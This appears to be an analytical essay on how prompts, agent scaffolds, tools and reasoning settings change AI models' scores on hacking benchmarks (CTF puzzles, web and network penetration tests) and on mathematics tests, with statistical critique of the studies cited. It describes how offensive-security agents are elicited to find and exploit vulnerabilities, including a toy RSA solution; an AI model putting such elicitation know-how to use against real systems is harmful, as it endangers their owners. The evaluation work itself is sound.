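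Choosing the best prompt after seeing the scores adds a further bias. Suppose all four prompts were equally good for Opus, and it had a 50% chance of solving each of 15 of the 58 tasks, with the other results fixed. Each prompt's total would then vary with a standard deviation of about 1.9 tasks, and the best of the four would beat vanilla by about two tasks on average, which is half of Opus's measured gain.

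*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports results for only the best-performing of six prompts given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 17 new tasks from a live university competition. With that prompt and the Sonnet 4.5 model, the agent solved 11 tasks. Most of the six prompts were nearly identical. One added a warning about pitfalls, another asked for patience with slow responses, another set a time limit, and another told the agent not to give up too early. Because the paper doesn't give scores for the other prompts, we can't tell whether any of these additions helped.

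Choosing the best of six prompts could have raised the score noticeably, because there were only 17 tasks. If the prompts were equally good and five of the tasks were toss-ups, the best prompt would on average solve about 1.4 more tasks than a typical one, or eight percentage points. An elaborate task prompt may also matter little when the scaffold has good instructions of its own. A proprietary agent in the same study solved 12 tasks with Sonnet 4.5. Its developers said that they had simply told it to "solve the challenge" and that its built-in instructions encourage long-term planning.

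### What the models did differently

In the Reveree experiment, the helpful prompts, ReAct and Reflexion, changed how the agents worked. Agents using them analysed the whole program from scratch about once per run, compared with about three times under vanilla and the ledger. They also checked candidate answers more often, averaging 0.13 and 0.15 on the paper's measure, compared with 0.03 for the other two prompts. Their runs were shorter too, with a median of 2.2 minutes for ReAct and 2.6 for Reflexion, compared with 4.1 for vanilla and 6.1 for the ledger.

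Benkraouda and colleagues argue that these changes explain the higher scores. They found the same contrast between successful runs, which tended to move from reading the program to writing a script that solves it, and failed runs, which repeated commands and reread the program. But the behaviour could also be a result of progress on the problem. A model that has understood a program doesn't need to keep rereading it, and it has an answer to check. Since only the prompt differed between the four conditions, it probably caused some of the change in behaviour, but it is less certain that the change in behaviour caused the extra solves.

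The ledger's extra writing may have hurt the GPT models by using up their budgets. GPT-5 reached its spending limit in 69% of its failures and GPT-5.4 in 73%. Codex almost never reached its limit, and it solved two more tasks with the ledger. But Opus reached its limit in 85% of its failures and still solved four more tasks with the ledger, so cost can't be the whole explanation.

Written plans can help in other settings. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) tested Claude Code on 20 tasks, with three runs of each, using a structured planning file in place of its usual to-do list. Claude Code updated the file after every command. The paper reports that such a file can make an agent more efficient, but that the paper's own planning software gives a larger improvement. This experiment compares two forms of memory, whereas the Reveree experiment compares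 a ledger with a default prompt that imposes no memory.

Benkraouda and colleagues also think that general-purpose prompts transfer poorly to reverse engineering. ReAct and Reflexion originally improved success by 20 to 34 points on tasks such as text-based household games, well above the 7 to 12 points here. The gains may also be smaller because the models have changed. The early ReAct experiments used models that tended to act without reasoning unless the prompt asked for it. Recent models often reason at length by default, so an instruction to think first may now add less on any kind of task. Separating the two explanations would require testing the 2026 models on the original games as well.

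### More reasoning, more money and more persistence

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers, had no consistent effect. On a subset of the NYU tasks, Opus solved 51.7% at low effort, 48.3% at its default high setting and 44.8% at extra-high. Codex and GPT-5 did worse than their baseline at medium effort and better only at the highest setting. The paper reports improvements from 24.1% to 34.5% for Codex and from 36.4% to 43.6% for GPT-5.

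Opus solved only one or two fewer tasks with each increase in reasoning effort, since the percentages fit 30, 28 and 26 solves out of 58, or 15, 14 and 13 out of 29. If the decline is real, the spending limit may be responsible, because more reasoning at each step costs more and leaves money for fewer steps. A test of reasoning effort under a fixed $3 budget partly measures this trade-off. An evaluator who wants the model's best performance should probably raise the budget along with the effort.

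The team also took tasks that a model had failed and ran them again with one restriction loosened:

- Raising the budget from $3 to $5 rescued 14% of 28 Opus failures and 10% of 29 GPT-5 failures.
- Raising the limit on planner rounds from 30 to 50 rescued 11% of nine GPT-5 failures, which is one task.
- Telling Codex to persist rescued 15% of 47 failures. A version that also ruled out giving up rescued 10% of 41.

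Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that most failures came from limited competence and few from a shortage of resources. Their analysis of where runs failed supports this. On the NYU tasks, models worked out the program's branching logic in 54% of both solved and unsolved runs, but they recognised its core algorithm in 76% of solved runs and only 46% of unsolved ones. A language model made most of these judgements without access to the run's outcome, and a human expert agreed with 53 of 60 of its judgements about what the models had understood.

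The low rescue rates, if anything, overstate how much the extra resources helped. Each rescue attempt was also a second attempt at the task, and some tasks would have been solved on a second attempt with the old settings. The study had no control group, so we don't know how many.

But a rescue rate of 14% isn't clearly smaller than the effect of a good prompt. For Opus it means four more solved tasks, as many as its best prompt added on the NYU set. Codex solved about seven more tasks when told to persist, compared with five more on the NYU set and one fewer on picoCTF when it used ReAct. These comparisons are rough, because the team didn't rerun the tasks the models had already solved, and the models might have failed some of them the second time. We also can't infer much from an extra $2 about the effect of much larger token budgets.

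Codex may have had more unused ability than the other models. It had the lowest solve rate of the nine under vanilla, but on average it completed the largest share of the stages that Benkraouda and colleagues use to track progress towards a flag. It gave up in 98% of its failures, so its low score is weaker evidence of inability than a similar score from a model that had used its whole budget.

### Telling a model how to work, and telling it where to look

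None of the four prompts gives the model a fact about the solution. Some evaluation prompts do, and this can change scores much more. Liu and colleagues tested such hints with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. At the lowest hint level, the agent receives only the website's address. The next level lists the vulnerable addresses within the site, which also reveals how many vulnerabilities to look for. The highest level adds the type of each vulnerability, for example SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an input.

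The rest of the prompt stays the same. It already encourages the agent a lot, telling it that its actions are authorised and that it should continue after its first finding. Six systems were tested, each a model paired with agent software (Claude Code for three of them). Each system had up to 150 steps per application and three runs at each level. The figures are average success rates per run.

| Model | Website only | Vulnerable addresses added | Types added |
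|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 32.1% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 20.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 14.5% | 20.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

Adding the addresses raised the six systems' average score from 10.4% to 19.3%. Then adding the types raised it only to 20.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was an exception, gaining about six points from each hint.

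The systems apparently had more trouble finding the vulnerable pages than recognising what was wrong with them. As further evidence of this, Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, without hints, detected 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the home page but only 11% of those six away. It was the only model that visibly used software to discover hidden addresses.

The pattern reversed in a second set of tasks, where the agent starts at the edge of a company-like network and tries to take over the machines inside. With a map of the network, the mean success rate went from 14.8% to 13.9%. Also telling the agent about specific known vulnerabilities and other weaknesses raised it to 23.0%. GPT-5.5 went from 31.7% to 32.5% with the map and to 46.3% with the weaknesses. The averages leave out 12 runs in which Opus 4.7 refused to continue. A hint seems to help most when it supplies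 the step the agent can't manage by itself, so a map doesn't help much if the agent still can't break into the next machine.

Hinted and unhinted scores measure different things. ReAct changes the protocol but not the task, whereas a list of vulnerable addresses does part of the task for the model. GPT-5.5's increase from 16.1% to 33.0% with hints is therefore not an elicitation gain. The hinted score estimates what the system could do for someone who already knew where the weak points were, which could be the right case to test if attackers are likely to have that information. Hinted scores also suggest how much success rates might rise with better searching. If a new prompt or scanning tool led GPT-5.5 to every vulnerable address, its success rate might approach 32%, and that gain would count as elicitation because the system would have found the addresses itself.

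Human users combine the two kinds of help. During the university competition, Tang and colleagues recorded 38 participants' conversations with an AI assistant. Participants with more experience of using AI for security challenges used recognised prompting techniques more often than less experienced participants (66% against 23%) and succeeded in more of their tasks (62% against 27%). The less experienced participants also made 91% of the requests that the assistant's safety rules blocked. One asked for a target's social security number without explaining that it was part of a puzzle.

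Prompting technique alone may not explain these differences, because the experienced users may also have been better at choosing tasks and spotting mistakes. One of the competition's puzzle writers, who reviewed some of the logs, thought that expert users did well partly because they told the assistant what they had noticed. For example, a high-scoring team mentioned that the server seemed to delay its replies on purpose, which would count as a hint in a benchmark.

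## What do tools and agent software add in hacking tests?

A tool can change the result of a hacking task by making a step possible, by reducing the work a step takes, or by using up time and text that the model needed for something else. A small made-up puzzle based on RSA can show all three effects. RSA is a common encryption method that turns a message m, written as a number, into c = m^e mod n, the remainder when m^e is divided by n. The number n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who knows the primes can find a number d such that e × d leaves remainder 1 after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), and can then recover the message by computing c^d mod n.

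Suppose the puzzle's source code sets p to the first prime after 90 and q to the first prime after 100, and prints e = 7 and c = 3,123. The solution is:

- p = 97 and q = 101, so n = 9,797
- (p − 1)(q − 1) = 96 × 100 = 9,600
- d = 2,743, because 7 × 2,743 = 19,201 = 2 × 9,600 + 1
- m = 3,123^2,743 mod 9,797 = 42, which is the flag

Real puzzles use primes with a hundred digits or more. A model may know every step and still fail, because one wrong digit ruins the answer. Python can do the last step with a single built-in function, but its standard library has no function for finding primes, so the model has to write one, perhaps 20 lines of code, without a mistake. SymPy, a free mathematics package, has a function called nextprime, which makes this step much easier. If SymPy is missing, the model must install it first. A failed installation can use up several turns, and in a scaffold that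 shows only recent outputs, the error messages can push the puzzle's numbers out of view.

### Python, packages and a five-minute limit

*Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Iordache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared three sets of tools on 15 cryptography puzzles. With the first set, the model could read the puzzle's files but not run code. With the second, it had Python with only the standard library, and with the third, it could also install any package or command-line program. Three models (two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku) each attempted every puzzle three times with each set, for 405 runs in total. Each run had a limit of 300 seconds and 25 steps.

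| Model | Reading only | Python standard library | Any package or program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.7% | 40.0% | 24.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 4.4% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 4.4% | 48.9% | 53.3% |

Python raised the average success rate from 5.2% to 43.0%, a gain far too large to be due to chance. On the RSA puzzles, the rate rose from zero to 57%. Iordache chose puzzles on which he expected tools to help, so the gain would probably be smaller on a typical set of hacking tasks. Even in this set, Haiku solved one simple cipher in all three attempts without running any code.

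Allowing packages lowered the total from 58 successful runs to 53. On the BabyRSA 2019 puzzle, successes rose from one run in nine to eight, because the models used SymPy's nextprime instead of writing their own code to find primes. But on the other 14 puzzles, successes fell from 57 to 45.

Iordache concludes that extra tools hurt models below a certain level of reasoning ability, and that the standard library is the best choice for most models. The evidence for both claims is thin. Grok 4.1 Reasoning succeeded in only two more of its 45 runs with packages than with the standard library. Haiku succeeded in seven fewer, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because each puzzle appears three times. Five of the 15 puzzles went unsolved in both setups, so they add nothing to this comparison. Haiku and Grok 4.1 had the same score with the standard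 library, so those scores give no reason to place them on different sides of a threshold. The claim about most models is also weak because only Haiku did better with the standard library than with packages.

With the standard library, 75 of the 77 failed runs hit the five-minute limit, so the scores measure what the models can do in that time. Haiku timed out less often in the third condition than with the standard library (44% of runs against 60%), although Iordache blames failed installations for the third condition's timeouts. Haiku's additional failures were two crashes and 12 runs that ended in some other way, perhaps at the 25-step limit, which looks more like distraction than lost time. Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by installing useful packages in advance, as Palisade's team did.

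A long description of the available tools may hurt an agent's performance less than a failed tool installation. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called STRIATUM-CTF that performed about equally well with 55 lines of context and with 4,147. The test used only 15 puzzles, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

### Keeping a debugger open

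Some programs work best when they stay open between commands. A person using a debugger pauses a program, looks at its memory, and then decides where to pause next. If the scaffold closes the debugger after every command, the model has to start again each time. *Hackers or Hallucinators* (2026), an analysis of automated hacking agents, describes an agent that has both a temporary command line for a single job in a clean environment and a persistent one that keeps its state.

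EnIGMA, the agent that solved 72 of the 100 high-school tasks in 2024, has a debugger and a remote connection that stay open between turns. It also uses worked demonstrations and a second model that summarises long outputs, so we can't tell from its total score how much the interactive tools contributed.

A comparison in *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that EnIGMA's whole package added little for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Udeshi and colleagues reran the simpler agent that came with NYU CTF Bench, the university-level benchmark. It solved 13.0% of the tasks, against 13.5% in EnIGMA's published results, a difference of one task in 200. EnIGMA did much better on binary exploitation (18.0% against 7.7%), where a debugger and an open connection should help most, but worse on reverse engineering and web tasks. On 50 puzzles from the training site HackTheBox, the simpler agent solved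 38% and EnIGMA solved 26%. However, Udeshi and colleagues copied EnIGMA's scores from its paper, and they suggest that recent model updates had helped the simpler agent catch up.

A script can often do the job of an interactive tool. *CTFusion* describes an agent that had no interactive tool and solved target_practice with a script. In this task, a program asks for a memory address and runs the code stored there. The agent decompiled the program and found a function that prints the flag. It wrote a short script that connected to the server, waited for the question, and sent that function's address. This works well when the agent can predict what the server will send. If it can't, it has to run the script, read the reply, extend the script and run it again, which is slower but often still possible.

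Palisade's success without interactive programs is only weak evidence against EnIGMA's approach, because its set of tasks included just one in binary exploitation.

### Dividing the work between agents

D-CIPHER, the scaffold that stayed fixed in the Reveree prompt experiment, divides the work among an auto-prompter, a planner and executors. The auto-prompter first explores the puzzle for up to five rounds and writes a prompt for the planner. The planner can run commands, but it can't write files or use the decompiler, so it has to delegate most of the work. For each job, the scaffold starts a new executor with an empty conversation. The executor sees its instructions, its own earlier reasoning and its last five actions with their outputs. When it finishes, it sends the planner a summary instead of its long outputs.

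The design is meant to limit the third effect of tools, the loss of attention and context. Udeshi and colleagues tested it by removing one part at a time on the 200 tasks of NYU CTF Bench, with a budget of $3 per task. They had developed the system on a separate set of 55 tasks, which reduces the risk that they tuned it to the benchmark.

| Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| NYU baseline agent | 13.0% | 6.0% |
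| D-CIPHER | 19.0% | 10.5% |
| D-CIPHER without planner | 14.0% | 9.0% |
| D-CIPHER without auto-prompter | 22.0% | 9.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved ten fewer tasks without the planner. If the two versions had different results on 20 tasks, and each difference was equally likely to favor either version, the gap between their totals would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 tasks, so the loss is probably real. But the planner's benefit may not come entirely from better focus, because the full system can also do more work. Its planner can start many executors with up to 100 rounds each, while the version without a planner has a single executor with at most 100 rounds.

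The results for GPT-4o are much weaker. It solved three fewer tasks without the planner, but it also solved three fewer when the team lowered its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 1.0 to 0.95. Udeshi and colleagues take the temperature result as a sign that creativity helps. I think it's more likely that such a small change had no effect and that the total can vary by three tasks between runs.

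The auto-prompter's value is also unclear. Sonnet solved six more tasks without it, mostly because its binary exploitation score rose from 12.8% to 28.2%. That is well above EnIGMA's 18.0%, even though D-CIPHER has no interactive debugger. The paper's headline score of 22.0% comes from the version without the auto-prompter, while its headline Cybench score of 22.5% comes from the full system. Reporting the better version for each benchmark makes D-CIPHER look slightly stronger than any single version was.

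He and colleagues attribute D-CIPHER's 5.5-point lead over EnIGMA to its division into three agents. *CTFusion* casts doubt on this. Its team ran both agents on 180 of the NYU tasks with the same three models, allowing up to three attempts per task and about $3 per attempt. EnIGMA led with all of them:

| Model | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 12.8% |
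| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 10.6% |

This doesn't establish that EnIGMA is the better agent, because the ranking seems to depend on who runs the two agents and how. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER scored 10.6% in three attempts, although its developers had reported 19.0% from a single run of the benchmark. The new set-up probably lowered its score. *CTFusion* connected both agents to its own server, and D-CIPHER had more failures related to infrastructure or execution. On tasks from live competitions, EnIGMA led with two of the models and tied with the third, but the largest difference was only about eight tasks out of 176.

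### Purpose-built agents and general coding agents

Newer models may need less help from special tools. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag* (2026) analyses agents' runs across several benchmarks and finds that, outside web tasks, the exploitation stage consists mostly of writing and running a script. A command line and Python are enough for that. The hacking tests in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) use a scaffold that is intended to preserve the model's maximum capability and gives it only those two tools and a way to submit its answer.

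Tang and colleagues directly compared scaffolds on 17 new tasks from a university competition. Each agent had up to three attempts per task, and the budget rose with each attempt.

| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With Sonnet 4.5, the general coding agent Claude Code solved eight more tasks than the Cybench agent and four more than the NYU agent, although researchers had built both for CTF tasks. Even if Claude Code solved every task the NYU agent did, a split of four tasks to none has a 12.5% probability by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the lead over the Cybench agent.

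Tang and colleagues blame the older agents' tools. Some replace familiar commands with custom functions, such as one for reading files, which the model may know less well. The NYU agent's network tool couldn't hold an interactive session, and neither older agent solved either of the two web tasks. Claude Code and the proprietary agent could use the terminal directly and install whatever they needed. This explanation comes from reading the logs, and nobody tested it by changing only the tools. The Cybench agent's short memory could also have contributed.

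The logs are fairly consistent with the results for EnIGMA and Palisade. A tool that keeps a connection open helps an agent whose other tools can't, but a capable model with an unrestricted terminal can usually set up its own connection. Haiku 3.5 apparently couldn't take advantage of an unrestricted terminal, since it solved three tasks with each of three quite different agents.

An agent with a terminal can still get stuck. In one reverse-engineering task, the proprietary agent tried to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its environment lacked. It spent the rest of its budget trying to make the program run. When its developers tried again with a human helping, the agent solved the task after a few suggestions, including one to examine the code without running it.

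In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) asked how much purpose-built software adds when the model is the same. They ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent (not the models of the same name), on 104 vulnerable web applications from the security company XBOW, and compared its scores with the published results of two purpose-built systems, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2. MAPTA divides the work among several agents, one of which validates the attacks. PentestGPT V2 has 38 tools, a memory and a method for searching through possible attacks.

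| Model | Codex, mean of two runs | Purpose-built system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 76.9% (MAPTA) |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 85.0% (PentestGPT V2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | – |

Codex's two runs with GPT-5 give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Both runs solved 70 tasks, but their results differed on 22 tasks. If a model solves a task with probability p, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice what the task adds to the variance of a single run's total. The variance is therefore about 11, and the standard deviation is about 3.3 tasks. MAPTA's lead of ten tasks is larger than chance would normally produce, but PentestGPT V2's lead of about five tasks could be luck.

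The leads could also come from differences in the set-up, because Dhakal and colleagues didn't rerun either system. They had to repair about 40 of the 104 applications, and the budgets didn't match. They point out that Codex's two runs together solved 77.9% of the tasks with GPT-5 and 88.5% with GPT-5.2, more than the purpose-built systems, but this isn't a fair comparison of the software because Codex gets two attempts and the other systems get one.

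Which general agent the evaluator chooses can matter more than whether the agent is purpose-built. With GPT-5, Codex solved an average of 70 tasks, compared with 55.5 for the coding agent OpenCode and 52 for Pi, another coding agent. Both gaps were larger than MAPTA's lead over Codex. OpenCode and Pi cost less than half as much per run and gave up earlier on many of the tasks they failed. Codex may also work unusually well with models from its own developer. Two prompts that added security instructions lowered Codex's average to 61 and 64.

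The newer model made a larger difference than any of this software. GPT-5.5 solved 96 tasks in each run with the same Codex agent. It had a higher spending limit than GPT-5 ($5 per task against $0.75), but it solved 89 of the tasks for $0.75 or less. Only eight tasks were left unsolved, so this benchmark leaves almost no room for a purpose-built system to do better. For tasks on a single web application, I think specialised software still added a few points with the GPT-5 models of 2025, and that nobody has yet measured what it adds with GPT-5.5 on a set hard enough to show a difference.

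The benefit can be much larger when the tools are hard to use. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that attacks computers with Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits. In tests, the agent hallucinated 16 of its 53 calls to Metasploit modules, and a correction component repaired ten of them. The full agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs. It succeeded in 50 without the correction component, and in 38 when a component that prevents repeated steps was also removed. These comparisons are with stripped-down versions of the same agent, though, and a good general coding agent might have avoided some of the errors by looking up the module names.

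The largest reported advantage comes from attacks on whole networks. In Incalmo, a system described by He and colleagues, a language model chooses high-level steps, specialised agents carry them out, and a separate service tracks the machines reached so far. Incalmo succeeded on 37 of 40 simulated company networks, while the best single agent succeeded on three. An attack on many machines produces far more information than a CTF puzzle, so it makes sense that organised memory would help more there. The gap also depends on how good the single agents were, and the large differences between Codex, OpenCode and Pi suggest that a better single agent could have narrowed it considerably.

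## How much does the prompt change mathematics scores?

Mathematics problems allow a cleaner test of the prompt than hacking tasks do, because a model can answer many of them in a single reply, so tool failures and forgotten clues don't affect the score. In 2022 the prompt had a very large effect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that changing only the examples in the prompt raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%.

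### Examples with and without working

The standard prompt contained solved examples, each with a question and a final answer. The chain-of-thought prompt contained eight examples that also showed the steps in between, and the model imitated them.

| | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Example: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three. How many does he have? | 11 | Two cans of three make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11 |
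| Test problem: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many does it have? | The model answers 27 | The model writes 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 |

The new examples helped only large models. The score of the smallest PaLM model, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps.

The style of the examples also affected scores. LaMDA 137B, an older Google model, scored 6.5% with the standard prompt. It scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% with steps written by three different people, and 11.1% with a concise version. Every version beat the standard prompt, so Wei and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on a particular style. But an evaluator who used only the concise version would have reported less than two-thirds of the best score.

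### Why writing the steps helps

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it answers immediately, it has to fit every step of the problem into that computation. Writing an intermediate step first, such as "23 − 20 = 3", adds the result to the model's input, so the model can use it in later steps.

This explanation implies that answering immediately should hurt most on problems with many steps. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this with three models that have no built-in reasoning phase. In one condition they had to answer GSM8K problems directly, within 32 tokens. In the other they could write out their steps, using up to 2,048 tokens. Answering directly cost between 54 and 68 percentage points on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The results for Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from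 Alibaba, show how the loss grew with the number of calculations in a GSM8K problem:

| Calculations needed | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| Written steps | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |

The last column has only 14 problems, but the drop between the second and third columns is based on hundreds. Under 1% of the direct replies had format errors, so the short limit rarely cut off an answer.

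Kurtulush notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the steps' content from that of the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens. An earlier test by Wei and colleagues separated the two for LaMDA. When they prompted it to write a row of dots before answering, it scored 6.4%, about the same as with the standard prompt. Writing the steps after the answer didn't help either (6.1%). So the extra tokens apparently need to contain useful intermediate results, though LaMDA had no training that might have taught it to use the dots.

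### Voting among many solutions

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the chain-of-thought prompt but changed how they chose the answer. They sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. This method, called self-consistency, raised PaLM 540B's GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4%, but it requires the model to write about 40 times as much text. Unlike pass@40, it produces a single answer, so nobody has to recognise the correct one.

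Voting works when wrong answers are more scattered than right ones. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and gives each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time. In 40 samples, the right answer gets about 16 votes and each wrong answer about two, so voting almost always succeeds. But if most of the wrong attempts make the same mistake, so that one wrong answer turns up 50% of the time, voting gives the right answer only about a quarter of the time, less often than a single attempt would.

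Voting also requires final answers that can match. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested chain-of-thought prompting and voting with GPT-4.1 Nano on six kinds of task, from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets. The average score was 0.28 with chain-of-thought prompting and 0.23 with voting. Two sonnets will almost never be identical, so a vote on sonnets has few matching answers to count.

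### Models trained to reason before answering

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write long chains of reasoning without being asked, because their developers used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that reached correct answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), GPT-4o, which lacks this training, solved 24.7% of a set of 2024 competition problems and wrote 711 tokens on average, about a tenth as many as R1. Even with a majority vote over several answers, GPT-4o scored below the reasoning models when the total number of tokens was equal. Voting raised R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7%.

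For such models, the usual way to get more steps is to raise the reasoning effort instead of rewriting the prompt. But Potatmitis and colleagues found that more effort raised costs without reliably improving results on their mixed tasks, and the effect on the hacking tasks was also inconsistent.

It is also harder to suppress reasoning with a prompt in reasoning-tuned models. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) tested an instruction to answer "in minimal tokens" on such models, which wrote 38% to 63% fewer tokens and lost only 1.4 to 3.9 points. These losses were smaller than Kurtulush's 54 to 68 points partly because the problems were easier and there was no hard limit, but also because the models still wrote much of their usual reasoning.

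Small changes in the wording of a prompt seem to make very little difference to mathematics scores. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes a test on problems from two competitions, AIME and HMMT. The prompts varied in wording, level of detail, answer format and the position of the problem. NVIDIA averaged eight runs for each prompt. The standard deviation of those averages across prompts was 0.77 points for Nemotron, 0.51 for a Qwen3 reasoning model and 1.14 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

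Even those figures may be mostly due to chance. Let p be the probability that a model solves a given problem. On a hypothetical set of 200 problems with an average p(1 − p) of 0.1, the mean score over eight runs would have a standard deviation of √(0.1 / (200 × 8)), or 0.8 percentage points, even if the prompt never changed.

Two smaller tests also found that changing the prompt usually had little effect on scores. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), five paraphrased system prompts changed a small reasoning-trained model's MATH scores only modestly. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and reports consistent performance across four instruction prompts, except in the older Llama3 8B.

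Worked examples are a bigger change to a prompt, and they can now lower scores. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, gave three models GSM8K problems with and without human-written examples:

| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" added | Best result with human-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
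| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Mathstral, which its developer tuned for mathematics, lost nearly ten points. On about 1,300 test problems, chance alone would produce a much smaller drop. The style of the examples seems to be the cause, because Mathstral scored up to 83.6% when the examples were its own earlier solutions. The evidence that human-written examples hurt Qwen is weaker than Pushkin and colleagues suggest. They write that these examples limited it to 83.4%, but their own results include a score of 87.6% with four examples, only one point below its score without any. Llama, the least specialised of the three, still needed some prompting to reason well.

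None of these three models reasons at length as R1 does. Results for R1 and its relatives are mixed. On puzzles set in worlds with altered rules, *Absurd World* (2026) reports that examples lowered R1's accuracy from 1.00 to between 0.88 and 0.98. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that examples helped smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. With five examples, the 32-billion-parameter version scored higher than with a direct prompt on all six datasets. The smallest gain was 0.6% in relative terms, while on another dataset the score rose from about 10% to 43.3%. A score of 10% seems very low for this model, so the direct prompt may have suppressed its reasoning, in which case the examples mostly corrected for a bad baseline.

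### Prompts packaged as tools

Models without reasoning training may gain more from a better prompt. Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025), in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, gave GPT-4.1 four operations that it could call while solving a problem. Its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 43.3%. By comparison, o1-preview, which does have reasoning training, scored 44.6%.

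The four operations break down the question, recall similar solved problems, check the reasoning so far, and go back to the last correct step to look for another approach. When the model calls one, the software pauses the solution, sends a fixed prompt with the relevant text to a fresh copy of the same model, and adds the reply to the original conversation. Unlike a calculator or a search engine, these "tools" return only the model's own writing, so they are prompts that the model can choose when to use.

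Ebouky and colleagues also allowed the model to generate code, although their main prompt told it to use Python only for calling the tools. If the model did any calculations in Python, part of the gain came from the interpreter.

The baseline prompt was also very plain, with just the problem and the words "Solve the math problem". The prompt for the tools included instructions to reason before answering, not to give up, and to put the answer in a fixed format, along with the promise of a million-dollar reward. Nobody tested those instructions without the tools or had the model write an equal amount of text in the baseline, so we can't say how much the four operations contributed.

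A separate comparison suggests that providing the steps as tools, rather than listing them in a prompt, affects scores. On 50 other mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 52.8% with the plain prompt, 66.0% with one long prompt that listed similar steps, and 80.0% with the tools. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored 75.8% with the plain prompt, 74.0% with the long prompt, and 80.0% with the tools.

### Chance on a 30-problem test

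GPT-4.1's two AIME scores equal 8 and 13 problems out of 30, and Ebouky and colleagues give no margin of error for them. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a single run on 30 problems is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091, or about nine percentage points.

For the difference between two independent scores, it is about 13 points. Both conditions used the same problems, which makes the comparison more precise. If each score came from one run, and GPT-4.1 solved five new problems with the tools and lost none, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If it solved six new problems and lost one, the probability would be 12.5%.

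The results for the open models are better evidence, because Ebouky and colleagues averaged more than eight runs of each. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 13.1% to 29.8% on AIME 2024 and Qwen2.5 32B from 17.2% to 32.1%, with standard errors of one or two points. The 7B and 8B models gained two or three points, which could easily be chance.

Averaging runs reduces only part of the error. The nine points measure how well one score predicts performance on AIME problems in general, and an evaluator who repeats the same 30 problems can't learn whether they were unusually easy for the model. Averaging does reduce the variation between runs, the error that matters when comparing two prompts on the same problems.

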